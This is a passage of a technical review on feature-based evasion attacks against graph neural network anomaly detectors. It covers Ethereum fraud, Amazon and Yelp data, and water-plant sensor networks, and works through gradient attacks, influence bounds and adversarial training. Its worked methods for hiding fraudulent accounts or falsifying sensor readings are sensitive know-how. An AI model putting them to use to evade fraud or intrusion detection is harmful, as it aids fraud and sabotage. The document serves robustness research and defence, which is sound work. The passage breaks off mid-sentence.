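# Robustness of Graph Neural Network Anomaly Detectors to Feature-Based Evasion

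## How graph neural networks detect anomalies and what feature-based evasion is

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data made up of items and the connections between them, such as bank accounts and payments, computers and their traffic, or the sensors of a water plant. It computes a representation of each item, a list of numbers, from the features of that item and the items connected to it. An anomaly detector built on a GNN turns these representations into scores and flags the items, connections or moments whose score passes a threshold. Feature-based evasion means altering the features after training so that a score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The detector then misses a fraudulent account or, if the attacker wants a false alarm, flags an honest one.

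A detector of fraud on Ethereum, a public blockchain, typically describes each account by statistics of its transactions, such as how often it transacts and how much it has received in total. The owner of a fraudulent account cannot edit these numbers directly, but can change them by making a few more transfers. Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy (2026), in *The Feature-Space Illusion*, tested this attack on 633,244 real transactions among 30,231 addresses. Against GATv2, a common type of GNN, it succeeded 78.4 per cent of the time with only two or three transactions, at a cost that was negligible compared with the proceeds of the fraud.

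Changing one feature is sometimes enough to evade a detector. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, studied detectors trained on Amazon data in which one feature is the length of the username, which a user can easily change. They let that length vary between 1 and 10 and held everything else fixed. For 29.1 per cent of the nodes they checked, some length in that range changed the decision, and in the example they show, a fraudulent account is classified as non-fraudulent. Across the Amazon data and a similar set from Yelp, changes to one feature could produce a wrong decision in up to 75.8 per cent of cases. These figures are probably towards the high end, because the detectors average over neighbours, and that design was the most fragile of three in their tests with altered edges.

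### Graphs and message passing

A graph $G=(V,E)$ has a set $V$ of $N$ nodes and a set $E$ of edges between them. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{uv}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and $A_{uv}=0$ otherwise. Row $x_v$ of the $N \times D$ feature matrix $X$ holds the $D$ features of node $v$. Edges can also have features, which in a payment network are the amount and time of each transaction.

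A feature perturbation changes $X$ (or the edge features) and leaves $A$ unchanged, while a structural attack adds or removes nodes or edges. In fraud data, the two can overlap. *Beyond Node Attributes* (2026), a study of phishing detection on Ethereum, defines twelve features that count and sum the calls and transfers into and out of each account. One new transfer can therefore add an edge and change both accounts' features.

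A GNN combines the two matrices by message passing. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, splits each layer into an aggregation step, which condenses the neighbours' representations into one vector, and a combination step, which merges that vector with the node's own representation. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, layer $k$ computes

$$h_v^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(W_1^{(k)}h_v^{(k-1)}+W_2^{(k)}\,\mathrm{aggr}\{h_u^{(k-1)}:u\in\mathcal N(v)\}+b^{(k)}\Big).$$

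Here $h_v^{(0)}=x_v$, the raw features of $v$. $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $\mathrm{aggr}$ is a sum, a mean or a maximum. Training sets the weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector $b$. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, which lets stacked layers represent nonlinear functions. After $K$ layers, a node's representation depends on every node up to $K$ steps away, so changing one account can change another's score.

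The main architectures differ in how much weight each neighbour gets:

- The graph convolutional network (GCN), from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), adds up the representations of the node and its neighbours. It multiplies each by $1/\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}$, where $\deg$ is a node's number of connections, so a neighbour with thousands of connections counts for little.
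- GraphSAGE, from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), draws a random sample of fixed size from the neighbours and aggregates it. It then places the result beside the node's own representation before applying the weights, which amounts to having separate matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ as in the formula above.
- A graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights. It computes a number for each pair of connected nodes from their current representations, then normalises these numbers so that the weights over a neighbourhood sum to one. GATv2 is a variant with a more flexible formula for that number.

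In a GCN, an attacker who changes features alters the messages but not their weights, which depend only on the connections. In a GAT, the same change also alters the weights.

How much the graph improves results varies considerably with the data. The GCN paper compared its model with an ordinary neural network that used only the features. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the GCN reached 81.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.1 per cent for the ordinary network. Results on fraud data can be quite different, as the scores below show.

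### What detectors take in and put out

The survey *Deep Graph Anomaly Detection* (Qiao, Tong et al., 2024) defines the task as learning a function that gives every abnormal item a higher score than every normal one. The item may be a node, an edge, part of a graph or a whole graph. No real detector separates the two groups perfectly, so an operator picks a threshold $\tau$ and raises an alarm when the score exceeds it. A lower $\tau$ catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. To avoid an alarm, an attacker must bring an account's score down to $\tau$ or below, so an account just above $\tau$ needs only a small change.

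**Supervised classifiers** learn from examples that people have labelled as normal or anomalous. They take in $X$ and $A$ and put out a probability $p_v$ that node $v$ is anomalous, which serves directly as the score. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one node is

$$\ell=-\big[y_v\log p_v+(1-y_v)\log(1-p_v)\big],$$

with $y_v=1$ for an anomaly and $y_v=0$ for a normal node. Edge classifiers work the same way on pairs of nodes, for instance to label one payment or one network connection. The Ethereum and Amazon detectors above are supervised node classifiers.

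**Autoencoders** need no labels. An encoder compresses the graph into short vectors, and a decoder tries to rebuild the features $\hat X$ and the connections $\hat A$ from them. Since most of the training data are normal, the model gets good at rebuilding normal nodes and tends to rebuild unusual ones badly. Qiao and colleagues give the score of an early and influential model of this type, DOMINANT, as

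$$s(v)=(1-\lambda)\lVert a_v-\hat a_v\rVert_2+\lambda\lVert x_v-\hat x_v\rVert_2,$$

where $a_v$ is the row of $A$ that belongs to node $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between errors in the connections and errors in the features.

**Forecasting models** suit sensor data, where an anomaly is a moment in time. *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Deng and Hooi, 2021) presents the Graph Deviation Network (GDN), designed for settings such as water treatment plants. GDN trains on data assumed to be normal. It takes in the last $w$ readings of every sensor and predicts each sensor's next reading. It also learns the graph itself, by learning a vector for every sensor and linking each sensor to the $k$ others with the most similar vectors. It then computes anomaly scores as follows.

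1. For each sensor $i$ at time $t$, take the absolute difference between the real reading and the forecast.
2. Subtract that sensor's median error and divide by the interquartile range of its errors, so that a noisy sensor does not drown out a quiet one.
3. Take the largest of these values over all sensors as the score for time $t$, since an attack or fault may touch only one sensor.
4. Smooth the scores with a moving average and raise an alarm if the result exceeds the threshold.

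Deng and Hooi set the threshold to the highest smoothed score on validation data. The detector labels each time step as anomalous or normal, and an operator can use each sensor's error to decide where to look.

In autoencoders and forecasting models, the data an attacker alters can affect both the model's output and the value that output is compared with. In GDN, for example, a false sensor reading is first compared with its forecast, then joins the window of past readings used to make later forecasts. An attacker can therefore hide an anomaly by making the reading more ordinary or by shifting the forecast toward the anomalous reading. The second method does not work against a classifier, because its score is not based on a comparison with the input.

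### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, when, by how much, and with what knowledge. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives definitions that most later work shares. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the resulting model is faulty. A direct attack alters the target node's features. An indirect attack, which the paper calls an influencer attack, alters only other nodes' features and relies on message passing to carry the effect to the target.

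Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, its training input and the labels. A grey-box attacker lacks some of this, typically the parameters, and uses the training labels to train a substitute model on which to develop the attack. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels and can only submit inputs and observe the scores or decisions the model returns. Few fraudsters have a bank's model parameters, so white-box results mostly describe a worst case.

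For evasion by features alone, with target node $t$ and true label $y_t$, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\hat X}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(\hat X,A)_t,\,y_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\hat X-X\rVert_p\le\epsilon .$$

The attacker looks for altered features $\hat X$ within the budget $\epsilon$ that make the trained model $f_\theta$ as wrong as possible about $t$. A direct attack may change only row $t$ of $X$, while an indirect attack may change only other rows. For a detector without labels, the anomaly score replaces the loss, and the attacker minimises it to hide an anomaly or maximises it to cause a false alarm. Poisoning is harder to compute because the parameters $\theta$ depend on $\hat X$, so every candidate change means retraining the model.

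The subscript $p$ says how to measure the size of a change:

- $L_0$ counts the altered entries, however large each alteration is.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single entry, so it allows the attacker to alter everything a little.

A budget has to be interpreted relative to the scale of the features. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation on standardised data, but a tenth of a currency unit on raw payment amounts. Using one $\epsilon$ for all features also does not fit most real attackers, who can change some features freely and others not at all. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives the example of a bank, where an attacker can simulate fake transactions but can hardly change a user's age. Liu and colleagues set separate lower and upper limits for every feature of every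 node, which let them allow changes to username length and keep the other features fixed.

Even such limits on feature changes can allow combinations that no series of payments could produce. A fraudster acts in the problem space, meaning real transactions or packets, and the detector's software computes features from these actions. Researchers cannot always use public datasets to check whether a combination is possible. *Beyond Node Attributes* found that the ready-made account features in its phishing dataset cannot be reconstructed from the transaction tables released with them.

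Research on attacks has focused mainly on changes to edges. Of the fourteen entries in Jin and colleagues' overview of representative attacks, only three alter features. This focus has not obviously changed since. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a broad survey, describes defences that clean the graph's structure or rely on it less, and *The Confidence Trap* perturbs only edges and outlines a feature-based version as an extension. A defence that has performed well against graph attacks may therefore have been tested against few feature changes or none.

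### Finding the perturbation: FGSM and PGD

Most white-box attacks on features use the gradient of the loss, which tells for each feature whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in the harmful direction:

$$\hat X=X+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X\,\ell(f_\theta(X,A)_t,\,y_t)\big).$$

Every feature the attacker controls moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, so the result uses the whole $L_\infty$ budget.

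A made-up account has three features, $(1.0,\ 0.4,\ 0.8)$. The detector computes $z=1.5x_1-1.0x_2+2.0x_3-2.5$ and converts it into a probability of fraud by $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Here $z=0.2$ and the probability is 0.55, above a threshold of 0.5. With $\epsilon=0.1$, FGSM lowers the first and third features and raises the second. All three shifts reduce $z$, which drops by $0.1\times(1.5+1.0+2.0)=0.45$ to $-0.25$. The probability falls to 0.44, so the detector no longer flags the account. The change has an $L_2$ norm of 0.17. An attacker with an $L_0$ budget of one could get the same drop by lowering the third feature by 0.225. With hundreds of features, many tiny shifts can add up to a large change in $z$.

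This detector is linear, so a single step already finds the best attack within the $L_\infty$ budget. A GNN bends: the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to what happens a full $\epsilon$ away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient at each:

$$X^{(s+1)}=\Pi_B\Big(X^{(s)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X\,\ell(f_\theta(X^{(s)},A)_t,\,y_t)\big)\Big).$$

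Whenever a step leaves the permitted set $B$, the projection $\Pi_B$ returns the result to it. For an $L_\infty$ budget, it clips each feature to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For an $L_2$ budget, it scales the whole change down to length $\epsilon$. With this budget, attackers usually step along the normalised gradient instead of its sign. For an $L_0$ budget, the projection can keep the largest changes and undo the others. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack uses gradient ascent because the attacker wants a higher loss.

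Both rules assume that features vary continuously, but counts and yes-or-no features are discrete, and Jin and colleagues warn that plain gradients can fail on discrete data. They describe an alternative that changes one edge or feature at a time, choosing the one with the strongest effect according to integrated gradients, which accumulate the gradient along a path between two values. For attackers who can change both connections and edge features such as amounts and timestamps, *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) proposes alternating between the two and projecting each back into its own budget. It leaves the experiment to future work, so it does not show whether the combination beats either attack alone on such data.

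### Measuring detection and evasion

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless when anomalies are rare. In the three blockchain datasets of *UniDetect* (2026), a fraud detection study, 1.06, 1.87 and 1.80 per cent of accounts are fraudulent. The first dataset has 1,991 fraudulent accounts, which implies about 188,000 accounts in all. A detector that flags nothing would be 98.9 per cent accurate on it. A detector that catches 80 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest accounts would make about 400 misses and 1,860 false alarms, so its accuracy would be slightly lower, at 98.8 per cent. If an attack then hid every fraudulent account the second detector had caught, its accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point.

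Two other quantities keep the honest majority from swamping the result. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

which is high only if both are. The second detector in the example has a recall of 0.80 but a precision of about 0.46, because the false alarms outnumber the hits, and its F1 is 0.58. The detector that never raises an alarm has a recall of zero and, by the usual convention, an F1 of zero.

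In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) retested several GNNs on Elliptic, a standard benchmark for Bitcoin fraud, and kept the later part of the graph out of training. A random forest, a much older method that combines many decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.821 on the 165 raw features and beat every GNN. On this dataset, at least, much of the usable signal is in the features rather than in the graph, and a feature-based attacker changes those features.

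Unlike F1, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not depend on a chosen threshold. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, and AUPRC measures the area beneath it. A perfect detector scores 1, while random scores give an area about equal to the share of anomalies, or 0.01 in the example. AUPRC is a good summary of how well a detector ranks accounts, but an evader has to get past one specific threshold. An attack can push many accounts just below that threshold while changing the ranking only modestly.

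Attack success rate measures that directly, as the share of attacked cases in which the decision changes the way the attacker wants. A test of hidden fraud should count only accounts that the detector flagged before the attack, because including those it already missed would count the detector's own errors as successful attacks. The rate is also specific to a particular attack and budget. As Liu and colleagues stress, failing to find an attack does not show that a model is robust, so a success rate obtained with PGD is a lower limit on what a better attacker could do within the same budget. Their own figure of 29.1 per cent comes from constraint solving, which establishes for each node whether any permitted change would alter the decision, whereas the 78.4 per cent of Frankart and colleagues is what one attack achieved.

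## How a small feature change moves a detector's score

Changing one feature by 0.1 can flip a detector's decision at one node and make almost no difference at another. How much the score changes depends on the connections between the changed node and the target, the trained weights, and how many other nodes change at the same time. For a GNN without nonlinear functions, a short formula gives the exact change in score. The formula is inexact for real detectors, sometimes by a lot, but much of the theory of feature attacks starts from it.

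### The linear approximation

Let $\hat A$ be the normalised adjacency matrix of a GCN, which holds the weights $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ between connected nodes. Here $d$ counts a node's neighbours plus the node itself, because each node is also linked to itself. A layer multiplies the representations by $\hat A$ on the left and by a weight matrix on the right, then applies the nonlinear function. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, drop the nonlinear function and follow the features through the layers:

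$$H^{(1)}=\hat A X W^{(1)},\qquad H^{(2)}=\hat A H^{(1)} W^{(2)}=\hat A^2 X W^{(1)}W^{(2)},\qquad\dots,\qquad H^{(L)}=\hat A^L X W,$$

with $W=W^{(1)}W^{(2)}\cdots W^{(L)}$. If an attacker replaces $X$ with $X+\Delta X$, the original output cancels and the difference is

$$\Delta H=\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W .$$

A detector with one score per node has a $W$ with a single column $w$. If $\delta_u$ is the change to the features of node $u$, the score of target $t$ moves by

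$$\Delta s_t=\sum_u (\hat A^L)_{tu}\;(\delta_u\cdot w).$$

The factor $(\hat A^L)_{tu}$ depends only on the graph. It sums over all walks of $L$ steps between $u$ and $t$, counting staying in place as a step, and is zero if $u$ is more than $L$ steps away. The product $\delta_u\cdot w$ depends on the trained weights and the attacker's chosen change. Changing features to which $w$ gives no weight has no effect, however large the change. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the best choice is the FGSM step. For a forecasting detector, the formula gives the shift in the forecast but not any change in the reading it is compared with.

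*Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) derives the same formula, with an unnormalised matrix, to study how distant nodes lose influence in a GNN. It then divides the effect of one node by the total effect of all nodes, which cancels the weights. Someone who knows the connections but nothing about the model can therefore estimate which nodes matter most to a given target.

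### One changed node and many

In the simplest case, a layer takes a plain mean. Suppose a node averages one feature over itself and three neighbours, and the detector multiplies the result by a weight of 2. A change of 0.1 at one neighbour moves the average by 0.025 and the score by 0.05. The same change at all four nodes moves the score by 0.2. With 100 nodes in the average, changing one moves the score by only 0.002, but changing all of them still moves it by 0.2.

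Averaging thus reduces the effect of one corrupted node but not that of a coordinated change across all the nodes. This holds for any number of layers, because repeated averaging still produces a weighted average, in which the influences on the target sum to one. Suppose each of the three neighbours also has three connections, and no two of them share a neighbour other than the target. A second layer of averaging then brings in six more nodes. The target's own features have an influence of 0.25, each neighbour's 0.125 and each of the six outer nodes' 0.0625. A change of 0.1 at one neighbour moves the score by 0.025, half as much as before, while the same change at all ten nodes moves it by 0.2.

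The coordinated result assumes a limit on the change at each node. If the limit instead applies to the total $L_2$ size of the change and is set at 0.1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over $n$ nodes moves the score by $0.2/\sqrt n$, which is 0.1 for four nodes and 0.02 for 100. This still moves the score more than putting the whole change on one neighbour, but a larger neighbourhood now offers some protection. Two studies with the same $\epsilon$ can therefore describe very different attackers if one limits the change at each node and the other limits the total.

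Some architectures dilute a feature change less. A GraphSAGE layer has a separate weight matrix for the node's own representation, so a direct attack partly bypasses the average. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums the neighbours' representations instead of averaging them. In the example, one changed neighbour would then move the score by 0.2 regardless of the number of neighbours, and 100 changed nodes would move it by 20. *PEANUT* (2026) compares the two architectures under an attack that also alters the graph, and finds GraphSAGE more resilient. Switching GIN from a sum to a mean made it equally resilient.

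Dilution also limits an attacker who adds a neighbour, for example by making a new payment. If a node averages over $n$ neighbours, adding one shifts the average by the difference between the new neighbour's features and the old average, divided by $n+1$. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) bounds the effect of injected nodes by the same two quantities, feature difference and degree. For someone training a GNN, dilution is a defect because it also weakens a useful signal from one neighbour. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) shows that this happens even over short distances when there are enough other neighbours.

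The score of a node with many neighbours is therefore hard to change through any one of them, but the node is a good place from which to attack the whole graph because it reaches many targets, particularly if those targets have few other connections. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, measure this reach by adding up a node's influence on every node in the graph. They show that the expected rise in the total loss is proportional to this sum for a GNN that aggregates by averaging, under some simplifying assumptions.

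It is less clear that density itself makes a graph more vulnerable. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir et al., 2024) proves an upper limit on the probability that a feature change within budget $\epsilon$ moves a GCN's output by more than $\sigma$. The limit is proportional to $\epsilon/\sigma$, to the product of the weight matrices' norms and to a sum over normalised walks. The paper concludes that feature attacks have more effect in dense graphs. But if every node has the same number of neighbours, the normalised walks from each node sum to one, so having more neighbours does not raise the limit. The paper's limit for GIN does grow with the highest degree in the graph, but it stays above zero even when $\epsilon$ is zero, so it is too loose to describe small changes.

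### What nonlinear layers change

Most GNNs use the nonlinear function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. As long as a feature change does not switch any unit on or off, the model behaves like a linear model without the inactive units. The formula then still holds, but the weights differ between walks.

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) assumes that every path through the network is active with the same probability $\rho$. The expected effect of a feature change is then its effect in a linear network multiplied by $\rho$. The assumption is crude because real units do not switch at random, but the linear approximation was fairly accurate in earlier experiments by Ma, Ding and Mei. When they attacked a GCN on the citation network Citeseer, the loss rose almost linearly with the size of the change over a wide range.

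A guarantee is harder to get. *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (2023) proves a limit on how sensitive a nonlinear GNN's output at $t$ can be to the features of $u$:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_t^{(L)}}{\partial x_u}\right\rVert_1\le (c\,m\,p)^L\,(S^L)_{tu}.$$

Here $c$ is the steepest slope of the nonlinear function (1 for ReLU), $m$ is the largest entry in any weight matrix, and $p$ is the number of units per layer. $S$ is the matrix that the network uses to combine a node with its neighbours. The bound still contains a power of $S$, so nodes far from the target still have little effect if $cmp$ is small. But the bound usually far exceeds the actual sensitivity, because it treats every weight as if it were the largest and had the same sign.

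The linear formula can also underestimate how much the score changes, which is the dangerous kind of error. For example, a detector with one feature $x$ might add the outputs of two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The sum is $|x|$, which rises from 0 to 1 when $x$ does. The formula leaves out ReLU, so the two units cancel and it predicts no change.

### How attention shifts the weights

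In a GAT the influence of each neighbour depends on the features, so a perturbation acts twice. For one layer with attention weights $\alpha_{tu}$ before the change and $\alpha'_{tu}$ after it,

$$\Delta s_t=\sum_u \alpha'_{tu}\,(\delta_u\cdot w)+\sum_u(\alpha'_{tu}-\alpha_{tu})\,(x_u\cdot w).$$

The first sum is the effect described so far. The second comes from moving attention between nodes whose features already differ.

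Suppose the target and two neighbours have a feature value of 0.8, a third neighbour has 0.2, and all four have an attention weight of 0.25. With a weight of 2 on the average, the score is 1.30. If the attacker lowers the third neighbour's value to 0.1 and the attention weights stay fixed, the score falls to 1.25. If the change also raises that neighbour's raw attention number by 1, perhaps through features that $w$ ignores, its share of attention rises from 0.25 to 0.48. The score then falls to 0.93, a drop about seven times as large. In a neighbourhood of 100, the same rise of 1 would increase the share only from 0.01 to 0.027, but a rise of 4.6 would increase it to 0.5. The rise needed to reach a given share grows with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size, so a large enough change in attention can undo the dilution in a large neighbourhood.

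Attention can also move away from a perturbed neighbour and weaken the attack. In the 2021 experiments of Ma, Deng and Mei, GATs lost more accuracy than GCNs on two of three datasets. They added one fixed vector, which altered 2 per cent of the features, to a small set of nodes that excluded the tenth with the most connections. On Cora, their strongest attack reduced accuracy from 85.5 to 68.8 per cent for a GCN and from 87.7 to 55.9 per cent for a GAT. On PubMed, another citation network, accuracy fell from 85.7 to 67.5 per cent for the GCN and from 85.2 to 52.5 per cent for the GAT. On Citeseer, the GAT lost slightly less than the GCN. They had designed the vector on separately trained GCNs, not on GATs. They did not freeze the attention weights to see how much of the damage remained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

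Two other studies support this but don't prove it. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust graph attention network with dynamic adjusted Graph*, started from the finding that slight perturbations badly degrade GATs, and corrected the attention by assuming that connected nodes resemble each other. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) shifted the mean and scale of node features and found GraphSAGE less affected than GAT. The study suggests this may be because GraphSAGE samples neighbours at random. Sampling should help little if an attacker shifts all the neighbours' features the same way, because any sample then contains that shift.

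### The distance to the threshold

A score can change substantially without changing the decision. Suppose an account's score is 0.12 above the threshold. Changing one of the four nodes in the averaging example lowers the score by 0.05, so the account stays flagged. Changing three lowers it by 0.15, which hides the account. With 100 nodes in the average, the attacker needs to change 60. In both cases the attacker must control at least 60 per cent of the total influence, because a fully coordinated change lowers the score by 0.2 and the margin is 0.12.

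Ma, Deng and Mei state this condition for classifiers. If an attacker adds the same vector $\epsilon$ to every node in a set $S$, a linearised GNN that averages misclassifies node $t$ when

$$\sum_{u\in S}(M^L)_{tu}>\frac{\text{margin of } t}{\text{effect of }\epsilon\text{ on the margin}},$$

where $M$ is the averaging matrix. The margin is the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival. In a detector, it is the gap between the score and $\tau$. *GAIM (2024)*, a later attack, fits the change to each node instead of adding one vector everywhere, which makes the denominator differ from node to node.

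The threshold explains a result from Ma, Ding and Mei, who perturbed 1 per cent of the nodes in a citation network, choosing those with the greatest total influence. The loss rose sharply, but the number of errors soon stopped growing. This attack reduced a seven-layer network's accuracy on Cora from 86.2 to 79.3 per cent when the best-connected 30 per cent of nodes were off limits. Choosing nodes at random reduced it further, to 70.7 per cent. The influential nodes tended to influence the same targets, and pushing a target further after the model has misclassified it adds no errors. When the researchers spread the attacked nodes over the graph, accuracy fell to 59.1 per cent.

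### The separation principle

So far the attacker has picked which nodes to change and then how. Mafi and colleagues ask for the worst choice of both at once, for an attacker who knows the weights and can alter every node. They start from a GCN with ReLU and relax the problem in two ways. They remove ReLU, and where features are yes-or-no values they allow fractional changes. The attacker then solves

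$$\max_{\Delta X}\ \lVert \hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\Delta X\rVert_F^2\le\gamma .$$

The norm in the objective is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and $\lVert\Delta X\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared changes. For a connected graph with undirected edges, a solution is

$$\Delta X^\star=\sqrt\gamma\;v_1w_1^{\top},\qquad (v_1)_u=\sqrt{\frac{d_u}{\sum_k d_k}} .$$

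The vector $w_1$ is the direction in feature space that $W$ stretches most. The matrix of feature changes has rank one, so every node's features move in the same direction and only the size of the move differs. This result is called the "separation principle" because the graph alone determines the sizes, while the direction depends only on the weights.

The stretch of a product is at most the product of the stretches. The matrix $\hat A^L$ stretches no vector by a factor of more than 1, the budget limits $\Delta X$ to $\sqrt\gamma$, and $W$ contributes at most its own largest stretch, so no attack can exceed the product of these limits. The solution reaches this bound because $\hat A$ leaves $v_1$ unchanged. In the averaging example, the pattern that survives every layer is an equal change at all nodes. In a GCN, which normalises differently, it is a change proportional to $\sqrt{d_u}$, so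 each node's share of the squared budget is proportional to its degree. A node with $d_u=100$ gets five times the change of a node with $d_u=4$ and uses 25 times as much of the squared budget.

Mafi and colleagues also claim that, with ReLU, the relaxed optimum is never below the true one. The absolute-value example above is a counterexample, because the linear model there predicts no effect. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how close the solution comes to the worst case.

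The main tests use two-layer GCNs on four citation networks. Each version of the attack has a total change of $\lVert\Delta X\rVert_F=10$ and uses random values in place of the node sizes, the feature direction or neither. The table gives the accuracy without an attack (%) and the percentage points lost under each version.

| Dataset (features) | Accuracy without attack | Loss: random direction, sizes from degree | Loss: random sizes, worst direction | Loss: both as derived |
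|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (yes-or-no) | 82.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 17.2 |
| Citeseer (yes-or-no) | 74.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Cora-ML (continuous) | 85.5 | 0.1 | 11.2 | 57.4 |
| PubMed (continuous) | 86.1 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 43.7 |

Both parts are necessary, but the table makes degree look more important than it is. Random sizes are positive at some nodes and negative at others, so the changes at neighbouring nodes cancel each other out. An attack that gave every node the same change in the worst direction was only 3 to 10 percentage points weaker than the derived one. Most of the gain over random sizes therefore comes from moving all nodes the same way, as in the averaging example, and degree adds a smaller amount.

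PGD with 40 steps reduced accuracy more than the derived attack on all four networks. It cut accuracy by 76.2 points against 57.4 on Cora-ML, and by 64.1 against 43.7 on PubMed. The linear solution is evidently not close to the worst case for a real GCN. The derived attack did beat PGD on average on three small networks of web pages, where linked pages usually belong to different classes. But the theorem does not cover those graphs, because their largest reported eigenvalue is above 2, which is impossible for the symmetric matrix in the theorem.

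For an attacker with a single target, Mafi and colleagues derive a different allocation, proportional to each node's influence on that target. This suits a fraudster who has one account to hide better than the degree-based version does. On Cora, five feature flips changed the decision for 23.0 per cent of targets when made at the target itself and for 19.0 per cent when made only at its neighbours. Nettack, an older greedy attack, achieved 19.5 and 16.5 per cent and took about 70 times as long.

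The derived attack also worked on other architectures when the features were continuous. With perturbations computed on a GCN for Cora-ML, GAT, GraphSAGE and two other GNNs lost between 56.0 and 58.3 points, about the same as the GCN itself. Neither GraphSAGE's averaging nor GAT's learned weights gave much protection when the attack changed every node's features. On the two datasets with binary features, the other models lost on average only 20 to 73 per cent as much as the GCN.

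### Training against the worst direction

Because the formula gives the attack directly, a developer can train against it without running PGD at every step. Mafi and colleagues call their procedure separation-principle adversarial training (SepAT). At each training step it updates $w_1$ from the current weights, builds $\Delta X^\star$ and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$R=\frac{1}{|V_L|}\sum_{u\in V_L}\Big(\lVert f(X+\Delta X^\star)_u-f(X)_u\rVert_2^2+\lVert f(X-\Delta X^\star)_u-f(X)_u\rVert_2^2\Big),$$

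where $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes. It includes both signs because ReLU can respond differently to a rise and a fall. The size of $\Delta X^\star$ grows from zero over the first 50 rounds of training, since penalising an untrained model at full strength made training unstable.

They argue that shrinking $W$ would not work, because halving all the weights halves the margins along with the effect of the attack. That argument applies only to uniform shrinking, since other limits on the weights can change their relative sizes.

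On the two benchmarks with binary features, SepAT raised accuracy under the derived attack from 16.0 to 41.3 per cent on Cora and from 15.4 to 33.2 per cent on Citeseer, at a total change of 10. The defended models still misclassified more than half of the nodes under attack. Accuracy without an attack fell by 0.5 points on Cora and 1.7 points on Citeseer. The size of the gains depends on the set-up, since the same attack left an undefended GCN on Cora at 65.4 per cent in the earlier test, which split the data differently.

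These figures also cover only the attack that SepAT trains against. Mafi and colleagues did not test it against adaptive attacks in other directions, and PGD was already stronger than the derived attack on undefended models. On PubMed, where features are continuous, SepAT raised accuracy under attack only from 40.6 to 42.6 per cent and lowered accuracy without an attack by 2.2 points. Mafi and colleagues attribute the small gain to SepAT handling only the feature direction and not the allocation over nodes, but its penalty uses the full $\Delta X^\star$, which includes that allocation. The cause of the small gain remains unclear, and it matters for anomaly detection because payment totals and sensor readings are also continuous.

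## Attacks on sensor networks through the target and its neighbours

An attacker who controls a sensor can shift its readings by any small amount, the kind of change that PGD computes. The attacker does not need to control the target sensor, because a forecasting GNN predicts each sensor's readings partly from the recent readings of others. False readings from those other sensors can move the forecast toward or away from the target's unaltered reading.

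Deng and Hooi describe a case of this in WADI, a water distribution testbed whose operators staged attacks on it. One attack fed false values into a flow sensor, all within its normal range. GDN gave its highest anomaly score to a valve whose reported status was correct. It had learned that the flow and the valve status rise together, so it forecast a rise in the valve status that did not occur. The effect was useful here because it exposed the attack, but it also shows that a false reading at one sensor can raise an alarm at another.

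### How GDN turns readings into alarms

GDN links each sensor $i$ to the $k$ others whose learned vectors are most similar to its own, $v_i$. Deng and Hooi used $k=15$ for SWaT, a water treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators, and $k=30$ for WADI, which has 127. The vectors do not change after training, so an attacker who alters readings cannot change the graph's links.

Next comes attention. Let $x_i$ be the last five readings of sensor $i$, each covering ten seconds. GDN multiplies them by a weight matrix $W$ and attaches the sensor's vector, which gives $g_i=v_i\oplus Wx_i$, where $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end. From $g_i$ and $g_j$ it computes the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and then the representation

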